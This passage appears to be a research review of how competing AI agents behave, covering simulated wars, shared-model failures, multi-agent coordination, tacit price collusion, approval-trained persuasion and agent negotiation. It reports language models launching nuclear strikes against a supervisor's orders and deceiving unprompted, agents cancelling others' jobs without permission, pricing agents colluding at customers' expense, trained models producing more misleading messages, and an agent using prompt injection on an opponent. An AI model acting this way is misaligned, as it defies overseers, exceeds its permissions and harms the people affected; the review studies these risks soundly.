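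Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began, and that the biggest jumps came with little trading. Events were most common just after the market's main session opened and just after it closed, when traders cancel many orders. These patterns fit a shortage of offers better than a chain reaction, but the researchers do not rule out other causes and did not have the full list of waiting orders.

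The critics' evidence is strong for the typical spike. When a large order lands in an empty market, a single error can have a big effect without a feedback loop amplifying it. But offers can be scarce because programs have reacted by withdrawing them. Human traders cancel orders too, as Henrichs and colleagues point out, though not within milliseconds. The flash crash combined a large order with withdrawn offers, but none of these studies shows that ordinary spikes tend to grow into anything like it. In 2007 and 2008, only about 9 percent of the seconds with an event had more than one.

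The spikes can also harm traders, because somebody who sold during such a crash may have received a bad price for no good reason. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the spikes had almost recovered after one trade, while about 30 percent had recovered less than a fifth of the drop after many trades.

### Language models in simulated wars

Unlike trading programs, which can do little except buy and sell, language models can threaten, bluff or attack, and some researchers have tested whether they escalate conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the best-known early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024. Five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, played the leaders of imaginary nations. They could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear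 weapons. Another model worked out the consequences of each move.

All five models escalated at first by a statistically significant amount, and in some games the escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones. Most of the models chose violent or nuclear escalation, but only rarely.

Those models are long out of date. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer ones, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the results were similar. Better reasoning did not stop models from taking catastrophic actions and deceiving others without instructions to do so, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

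However, a rare nuclear strike in a thousand role-played games gives no estimate of how often one would happen in a real crisis. Nobody dies in the games, and a model may treat the scenario as fiction, in which a crisis usually leads to a dramatic ending. The researchers also choose which actions are available, and these can include a nuclear strike, which armies have strong reasons not to let software order.

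The experiments are more relevant to AI models that advise people. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and expect the companies' models to assist existing military tools. If two governments' AI advisers both lean towards a stronger reply, k may be above 1 even when a person makes each decision. Researchers could test this by having officers play the same crisis with and without a model's help.

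### Many agents, one model

Rivals that rely on the same AI may also fail together without reacting to each other. If 100 banks use trading agents that each have a 1 percent chance per day of mistakenly selling everything, and the mistakes are independent, ten or more banks will sell by mistake on the same day about once in 13 million days. If all 100 use the same model and the fault lies in that model, every bank sells on one day in 100. Both cases average one mistaken sale per day, but 100 simultaneous sales are much more dangerous than one a day, which the other banks could easily absorb.

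Using more models would help. If half the banks used a second model with unrelated faults, trouble would occur about twice as often but would nearly always involve only 50 banks. Adding more banks that use the same model wouldn't help.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) develops this argument mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee work for the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives their personal views. They show that when many agents share a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which companies build their products), part of the risk remains however many agents there are. They add two ways trouble could spread. Agents might depend on each other's output, in which case outbreaks die out below a threshold and grow above it, much as in the equation for k. Agents might also defer to each other more under stress, which would make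 them behave alike even if they didn't share a model.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. They also expect each company to spend too little on prevention, because some of the damage from its failures falls on others. The strongest version of their conclusion concerns irreversible harm and assumes that no review can intercept the harmful action. Much financial harm, however, is partly reversible. On 6 May 2010, for example, exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades later the same day. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting the theory to real markets the main open problem.

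A small experiment shows how identical agents can get in each other's way even when none of them malfunctions. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had to choose between two resources, A and B, to do a job. An old report said that A had no capacity. The researchers then sent one agent to A, where it succeeded, and showed this result to the nine agents that still had jobs to do.

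In one version of the test, with agents running on Anthropic's Haiku model, all nine switched to A in every one of 24 runs. A could handle only six jobs, so three agents failed while B went unused. An agent that chose B while the other eight chose A would have been certain to succeed, compared with a two-in-three chance at A. The group could have finished eight jobs instead of six by splitting up. The new information was correct, but every agent used it in the same way. Agents built on different models might have split up by accident.

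### One agent for each person

Agents can also do badly when they serve different people who have to share something. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator (one agent acting for everyone) with teams in which each person had their own agent. The study ran 77 scenarios in four settings, using up to five leading models.

In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each wanted a change included in a software release, but there wasn't time to test them all. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, so that somebody with a routine appointment had to move. In the fourth, groups ordered food, reserved restaurants or booked trips together, and one person had a special request. With Claude Opus 5 as the agent, and messages allowed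 between agents, the first three settings came out like this:

| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator granted the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

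Few of these failures looked like runaway escalation. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol that took any action fell from 82 to 25 percent. No agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The groups in which this happened usually got more valuable work done, though possibly at the expense of the people whose jobs were cancelled.

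Letting agents message each other did not always improve results. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams had an 81 percent success rate when their agents could read shared patient notes but not message each other, compared with about 70 percent when they could message.

Timing was the main problem in group bookings. In at least 94 percent of completed team runs, somebody had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But the message had reached that agent by the time it acted in only 47 to 67 percent of runs, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked agents from checking out until they had read all their messages, which, like the halt in Chicago, gave slower information time to arrive. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases with this block, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran them unchanged.

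Adding a lead agent improved the computing results at every team size. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95 percent, higher than the coordinator's rate without those instructions. These failures were therefore not an inevitable result of giving each person an agent. All of them occurred in simulations, and the coordinator had the advantage of seeing every request in one place.

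All the remedies need someone who can set rules for every agent, such as an employer, a clinic or a booking platform. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may have no such authority. Rivals also have less reason to accept a coordinator than coworkers who share a budget. If competing shops let one agent set all their prices, their agents would stop interfering with each other, but the shops would also stop competing and customers would probably pay more.

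## Do rival systems collude instead of fighting?

Separate agents can end up charging what a single owner would charge just by watching each other's prices, without a coordinator or any messages. The market then looks calm, and the companies in it have no reason to complain, but their customers pay higher prices. The arguments about escalation and waste don't cover this case, because both assume that rivals keep fighting.

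### Why a shop might not undercut

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, use a simple market that shows the incentives. Two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 cents. Every day, 1,000 customers buy one each from the cheaper shop, as long as it charges no more than 36 cents. If the prices are equal, the shops split the customers. With prices in whole cents, one shop's daily profit is:

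| Prices | This shop's profit |
|---|---|
| Both shops charge 36 cents | $130 |
| This shop charges 35 cents, its rival 36 | $250 |
| Both shops charge 11 cents | $5 |

The competitive price is about 11 cents, because the shops can keep undercutting each other until another cut would leave no profit. The joint-profit price, which a single owner of both shops would choose, is 36 cents. A shop that undercuts this price by a cent earns an extra $120 that day. If its rival then charges 11 cents for good, the shop earns $125 less on every later day, so by the end of the second day the cut has left it worse off.

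Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition for high prices to last:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

Here δ (delta) is what a dollar earned in the next round is worth to the seller today. C is the profit at the high price, D the profit from undercutting once, and N the profit at the competitive price. In the example, δ must be at least 120/245, or about 0.49. With four shops it must be at least 0.75, because each shop has a smaller share to lose and more customers to win. With two shops that notice an undercut only half the time, it must be at least 0.66.

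Most companies are patient enough to meet these conditions, especially if software lets them change prices every hour. But the formula shows only that high prices can last, not that rivals will start charging them. Managers who discuss doing so with their rivals risk breaking the law.

### From learning programs to petrol stations

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that software could learn to collude without communicating. Their programs set prices by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. Each program kept a table with a score for every price it could charge after every combination of prices in the previous round. After each round, it updated one score using the profit it had just made and the best score available in the next round. Because the table included the rival's last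 price, a program could learn to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price.

The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, although nobody had told them to cooperate (Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*).

Programs like these learn slowly. When Keppo and colleagues trained their own, they waited until the programs' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which would take more than 11 years at one round an hour. Lee also cites critics who think some apparent collusion happens because programs stop experimenting too early to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. The outcome also depends on the learning method. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other methods in every combination in their two-shop market, and 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices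 after ten million rounds.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that margins, the gap between price and cost, rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This pattern fits tacit collusion better than a gain in efficiency, since software that only helped a station predict demand should have helped a lone adopter too. Brown and MacKay, by contrast, found that one fast seller was enough to raise prices among online shops. The two studies may reflect different mechanisms, and neither research team could observe what the software was doing.

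### Two copies of GPT-4

Language models can set prices without years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival companies over 300 rounds. The companies' products differed slightly, so a small price cut won some customers but not all. Each agent could see both companies' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was software. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximized the companies' combined profit was about 1.93.

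Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. Both made maximising long-run profit the agent's top priority. One also ruled out anything that would undermine profitability. The other invited riskier experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The version that stressed profitability led to much higher prices, with total profits close to a monopoly's, and in some runs the price exceeded the one that maximizes joint profit. The reminder about undercutting added no new information, since agents without it gave the right answer when asked. It seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

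The agents' notes suggest that avoiding price wars is one reason for the high prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then rewound the runs to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. It raised its price by about 5 percent of the monopoly mark-up on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. The notes therefore affect prices, but too little to explain most of the gap.

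Actual punishment was mild. With the profitability instructions, an agent responded to a rival's 10-cent cut by lowering its own price by about 1 cent in the next round. If the rival's cut lasted, the same estimates imply an eventual response of about 2 cents. These averages could include a few harsh reactions, but they are far smaller than the 25-cent drop that deters undercutting in the two-shop example. The agents may keep prices high mainly because they are reluctant to cut, not because cutting would cost them much. A bolder rival could take advantage of that by undercutting them.

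Fish and colleagues report that the result also holds for the newer GPT-5.2. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker version of the result with DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model. Average prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profitability instructions, but in only 29 percent of runs with the other instructions.

### When the rivals differ

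Two copies of one model with the same instructions should find it unusually easy to coordinate. Keppo and colleagues tested sellers that differed. In one test, a patient agent, instructed to take future profits into account, competed with a short-sighted one that considered only the current round. In another, both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. The table shows how far average prices were above the competitive price for a small open model from DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

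| Sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one doesn't | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |

Differences between sellers lowered prices with both models, as the formula predicts. But "fragility" describes the DeepSeek results much better than the GPT-5-mini ones, where unequal sellers still charged far more than two equal DeepSeek agents did. Each GPT-5-mini figure comes from only five runs.

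Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Their figures understate how much remains, because they compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers lower that price. It is 1.37 for three sellers, according to Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, and 1.33 for four, according to Lee. The same equations give about 1.31 for five. Using those prices changes the picture:

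| Patient DeepSeek sellers | Average price | Rise reported | Rise over the right competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged the price that maximizes their joint profit, and four raised prices by about as much as two did. Coordination was slower with more sellers. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to settle on a price, four took 542, and five never settled within 1,000 rounds. For five sellers, the table shows the lowest price offered in the last round, so the average was probably higher.

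### Which model, and what it can see

Real rivals may also buy their software from different companies. Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market, using the cheapest models from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each allowed. Lee ran each mix of sellers 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. In the table, 0 percent is the profit from normal competition and 100 percent is the profit a single owner would make. The joint-profit price was 2.05.

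| Four sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned so little because their prices drifted too high and drove customers away. These customers were worse off than they would have been under a monopoly, so low profits don't prove that sellers are competing.

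Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Across the mixed markets, sellers captured 31 percent of the extra profit, compared with 40 percent in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much depended on which models were mixed. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than the others' usual opening prices, and markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices. The market with one of each model came close to competition. These were all small models, and the ranking could change with the next release.

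Lee's agents also rarely responded right away to being undercut. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and made more money. Undercutting was profitable, but prices still stayed above the competitive level.

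Bichler and colleagues got opposite results from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, by changing how they used it, although Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model. In the market with a 10-cent cost and a 36-cent ceiling, some agents set a price every round after seeing the full record of both shops' prices. With these agents, customers kept 15 percent of the possible gains from trade, which implies an average price of about 32 cents. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. With them, customers kept 95 percent, which implies an average price of about 11 cents.

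The two findings are compatible. Lee found differences between models given the same prompt and information, but the conditions can matter as much as the model. In a further test with slightly different products, Bichler and colleagues found that either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary roughly halved the price rise. Making the agent choose from a fixed list of prices had little effect.

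Hiding prices from only one seller is less reliable. In one run where both agents could see each other's prices, one charged 36 cents throughout the last 100 rounds. The other undercut it slightly in a third of those rounds and took 66 percent of the profit, and customers paid almost the full 36 cents. In another run, the undercutting agent could not see its rival's price, and the average price was 26 cents, still far above the cost of 10 cents. One run of each is too few to be conclusive, but the difference is in the same direction as Keppo and colleagues' results.

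### Telling agents not to collude

A company could tell its agent to compete. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. When Garra warned agents with the profitability instructions that somebody was monitoring the market, prices fell from 57 percent to 24 percent of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

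These experiments used different models, wording and markets, so a prompt that works in one may fail in another. Companies also have little reason to add an instruction that lowers their profits, and a regulator would struggle to check that they were still using it.

### Why competition law struggles

Competition law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, not high prices themselves. This makes sense for human sellers. A shop that keeps its price high because it expects a rival to match any cut is making an ordinary business decision, and a court could hardly order it to charge less without deciding what the price should be. An agreement involves a definite act that the court can punish, such as a meeting or an email.

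Pricing agents may leave no such evidence. The economist Timo Klein warned in 2020 that prosecution may be very difficult if companies don't know what strategy their software has learned. Fish and colleagues describe a well-meaning merchant who asks GPT-4 whether it would collude and gets a firm no. The merchant's agent could still keep prices high. Reading its reasoning may not help, because Lee and Park found that GPT-5 accurately described the influences on its prices and still charged more than the competitive price.

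American officials have said they will not accept ignorance as an excuse. In a 2026 speech, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said, "'The model did it' is not compliance". But a company can fully understand its software and still have made no agreement with anyone.

The most prominent recent case avoids this problem because it concerns the sharing of private data, which a court can forbid. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competitors' non-public information. The government published a proposed settlement in 2026. Keppo and colleagues say their experiment supports forbidding such sharing, since prices fell when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. But any customer in an ordinary shop could have seen those prices, and a ban on sharing private data would not affect two agents that only watch each other's websites.

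Even if the law covered them, courts would have to decide whom to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that kept the price up usually earned less than the one that priced just below it. Punishing the seller that kept the price up would spare the one that gained more, but punishing the one that gained more could mean fining a company for charging less than its rival.

A penalty based on price would not require proof of an agreement. Garra simulated one that grew with how far and how long a seller charged more than the competitive price. With the profitability instructions, it cut prices from 57 percent to 8 percent of the way to the joint-profit price, although nobody had told the agents about the penalty. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly, but a real regulator would have to estimate it, and the companies would have reason to dispute the estimate.

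## Does competition reward deception and hide its results?

Lies and poor bargains are harder to spot than high prices, and competition might encourage both. If misleading people wins sales or votes, the selection pressures that Hammond and colleagues describe will favour agents that do it. People who lose out may not find out, and then nobody corrects the problem. So far, experiments support the worry about unnoticed losses better than the worry about lies.

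### Training a model to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches based on Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. Their instructions told them to stay faithful to the source. The training had three steps:

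1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read both messages while playing 20 different characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. It wrote down what each character thought and which message they chose.
3. The researchers trained the model on the message that most characters preferred and discarded the other.

This method is called *rejection fine-tuning*. In a second method, *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the characters' thoughts, and this could teach it which parts of a message had worked.

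Each trained model then competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misleading or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, with gains in percentage points above an even 50 percent:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** gain in wins | +0.5 | +5.9 |
| Misleading pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
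| **Elections:** gain in wins | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Statements with unsupported figures | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Statements with populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| **Social media:** gain in wins | +7.5 | +2.4 |
| Posts with unsupported figures | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Rejection fine-tuning raised every rate of misleading or harmful content. El and Zou call this pattern "Moloch's Bargain", meaning competitive success at the expense of alignment.

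The percentages emphasised in the paper make the changes sound larger than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 percent, or about 32 more posts in 1,024. Misleading pitches from Llama rose by 14 percent, or about three more in 1,024. Llama's social media disinformation fell by 29 percent. The paper's summary also pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. This mismatch doesn't exaggerate the problem, because Llama's own rise was 26.2 percent.

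### How much did lying help?

Lying can explain only a small part of the models' success if GPT-4o caught most of the lies. The share of Qwen's posts with unsupported figures rose by 3.1 percentage points. If all of these extra posts won, and half would have won anyway, they would account for about 1.6 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained. The same calculation for Llama's sales pitches gives less than 0.2 of 5.9 points. The rest must come from something else, such as a livelier style, or from deception the checks missed.

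The checks for disinformation and populism were crude. GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it contained any figure that wasn't in the source text. This rule would flag a true figure that the model writing the message had learned in training, and would miss a lie without a number. In one example, Qwen or Llama reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was "at least 78". The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back", which an honest candidate might use. When El and Zou labelled 100 messages themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o on 88.

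They also tested pairs of pitches for 49 products on 38 volunteers. In each pair, one pitch was by the Llama model trained with text feedback and the other was by the original. The volunteers preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the result with simulated shoppers. This is good evidence that a seller can use simulated shoppers to write pitches that real people prefer. It doesn't show that people fell for lies, because only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading at a rate of 2.6 percent.

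The experiment also does not isolate the effect of competition. During training, each message competed only with another draft by the same model, and no rival responded. A monopolist who wanted more sales could train its model in the same way. Training a third version on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from rewarding popularity rather than from extra training of any kind.

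### When customers can check

Simulated audiences show what a model learns when it gets rewards for approval and nobody checks its claims. In a real market, a lie pays only if

G > pL

Here G is the extra profit from the lie, p is the chance that customers find out, and L is what the seller then loses in refunds and reputation. If G is $2 and L is $40, lying stops being profitable once customers catch 5 percent of lies. In the simulation, p was zero because the shoppers chose between two pitches and never received the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and punish false claims.

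The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misleading pitches rose by 18 percent and populist language by 19 percent, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6 percent.

Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini, which gained up to eight points in sales, but they report only its success with audiences, not whether it became more deceptive. OpenAI's system blocked training on election material but allowed it on sales and social media. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage among current Claude agents, but these are different problems from misleading customers.

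Each of these training runs took one or two hours on a single high-end chip, so a small company could easily do the same. If it checked only its sales figures, it would probably miss three extra misleading pitches in a thousand.

### Competition that rewarded cooperation

Competition can also favour good behaviour. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, which receives twice the amount given. The giver gets nothing back from that exchange, but later partners can see how it behaved. The richest half of the agents survived into the next generation, and new agents based their strategies on those of the survivors.

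Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents kept cooperating, even though a selfish agent keeps more in any single exchange, and they ended up much richer than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. The Claude groups did even better when agents could pay to punish others, but this option didn't help the other two models. Results varied between runs of the same model.

These models are out of date too. Each group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a generous group would survive if a ruthless rival joined it. But it suggests one reason El and Zou got a different result. The agents in this experiment could see how their partners had treated others, whereas El and Zou's simulated shoppers knew nothing about a seller's record.

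### Losses that nobody noticed

A person can also get a bad deal without anyone lying. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings among colleagues. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade. Each agent had $100 to spend, and for a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard that the buyer already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods.

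Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but only one led to real exchanges. In that version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

People with Opus agents made about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of a typical item's price. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

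The participants barely noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

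Participants weren't necessarily wrong to call the deals fair. If the bike's owner would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80, both would gain at either price. The seller's $27 loss appears only when compared with the deal a better agent would have made. Participants may also have cared more about what they bought than about saving $2.45 at a colleague's expense. They were all volunteers from one AI company, and not all of them finished the survey. People with more at stake might look more carefully.

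### Why an unnoticed loss matters

Human oversight depends on people noticing that something is wrong. In Project Deal, a weaker agent could follow its instructions and tell the truth but still get its user a worse price. A user who didn't notice would have no reason to replace the agent, so the competition that Krier relies on would not drive it out.

One person usually makes too few deals to tell. A standard formula for the number of deals someone would need to make with each of two agents is

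n = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

Here d is the average difference in price between the agents, and σ (sigma) is the typical variation in price between similar deals. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms. If d is $2.45 and σ is $10, a person would need about 260 deals with each agent. A platform that handles thousands of deals a day could collect enough data in a few hours.

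The company that supplies the agents may therefore be best placed to find the problem. It might not want to tell customers that its cheaper agent loses them money, although it might if this would persuade them to buy the expensive one. A regulator could require platforms to publish how much users of different agents pay for similar items.

### A market for books

Users can also lose out because an agent doesn't know what they want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each offered a book, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking put 61 percent of pairs in the same order as its user's, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

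Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about people, and that they traded well with what they had. A stronger model can bargain harder for a book the user doesn't want, so asking the user more questions may help more than using a better negotiator.

The researchers also reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their users liked less so that everyone would get one. Many people might approve, but those who didn't could object only if they knew about it.

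The same report describes how Anthropic is trying to develop rules for such negotiations. The company has asked law firms how lawyers serve their clients while still reaching fair results. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side.

### Creating value and moving it around

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested agents on a deal with a known value. This makes the result easier to judge than a second-hand bike deal, where nobody knows exactly what the bike is worth to each side. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop sells it for $60. The shop knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, but the supplier doesn't. The agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

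If average demand is 40, the best order is 40 units. Demand varies, so some units may go unsold, and the shop can expect about $2,160 in sales. The units cost $1,200 to make, so the deal creates about $960 in total profit. If the shop pays the supplier $1,680, each side makes $480. If it pays $2,300, the supplier makes $1,100 and the shop loses $140.

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. When two copies of the same model negotiated, they reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gain. Most of the missing gain came from poor terms in deals that were profitable for both sides. Agents took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. They were told that each round of delay made the deal less valuable, and after counting that loss, they kept only 66 percent of the gain. But a round takes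 an AI agent only seconds, so the real loss from delay may be much smaller.

The cheapest and oldest group of models agreed to deals that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-range models and none for the best. GPT-4o-mini made such deals in 36 percent of its negotiations. In 109 of 138 such errors, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from sales. These agents often sounded confident and strategic even when their sums were wrong, so a manager who read the conversation might be reassured. A simple program that calculates each side's expected profit would catch the error.

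Better models could also shift money to their own side. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. This agrees with Project Deal, where all the agents also came from one company. Between companies, general capability was a poor guide to how well a model bargained. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, kept 27 percent of the gain when it sold to the other companies' top models, compared with 48 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who picked an agent by its general test scores could miss this weakness.

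Instructions mattered much more here than in Anthropic's markets. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. In the tests with the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share of the gain ranged from about 26 percent when the buyer was impatient to 67 percent when the seller was. Unlike an instruction to be tough, which changes how an agent bargains, telling both agents that one side would lose more by waiting changes who has the stronger position.

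### Did the agents gain by misleading each other?

Some agents tried to mislead their opponents. Buyers with high demand acted as if it were low in about 14 percent of their turns. Some agents also appealed to fairness in their messages while privately reasoning about their own profit. Human negotiators do these things too, and the theory behind the game predicts that buyers will sometimes hide high demand.

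Liang and Xu then removed the messages, so that agents could exchange only numbers. The buyer's average share barely changed, which suggests that persuasive or misleading talk did not strongly favour either side. Only four of the nine models showed a detectable shift, two towards buyers and two towards sellers. Without messages, agents also reached slightly fewer deals (96.4 percent instead of 98.9) and captured less of the possible gain, so on balance talking helped them to cooperate.

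This doesn't prove that deception never helps the deceiver. A buyer can hide high demand without saying anything false, by offering to buy a small quantity. Agents may also find other ways to cheat. 凤凰网 describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School that included more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, an agent used *prompt injection* (slipping instructions into text that another AI system will read) to try to make its opponent reveal private information.

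### Which results stay hidden

El and Zou's experiment is about systems whose behaviour is hard to explain. A company can ask for honest pitches, reward sales, and get a few more false claims without knowing why. But the company can still read the pitches. Before publishing a pitch, it could have software compare it with the product description, much as GPT-4o did in the experiment.

The problem in Project Deal was that no user could see enough of the market. Even if the model's inner workings had been published, the bike's owner would not have learned from them that another agent could get $65. Liang and Xu's buyers kept a secret on purpose, but they held it from the start under the rules of the game, and competition gave them a reason to protect it.

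None of these experiments tests whether secretive companies beat open ones. Shahidi and colleagues come closer when they predict that sellers will make prices harder to compare, but that is still only a prediction. A direct test would let customers choose between sellers that publish their agents' past results and sellers that don't. Competition would reward openness if customers avoided the secretive sellers. If they instead bought from whoever wrote the best pitch, sellers with poor records would benefit from keeping those records hidden.

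## What happens when both sides of a dispute automate their paperwork?

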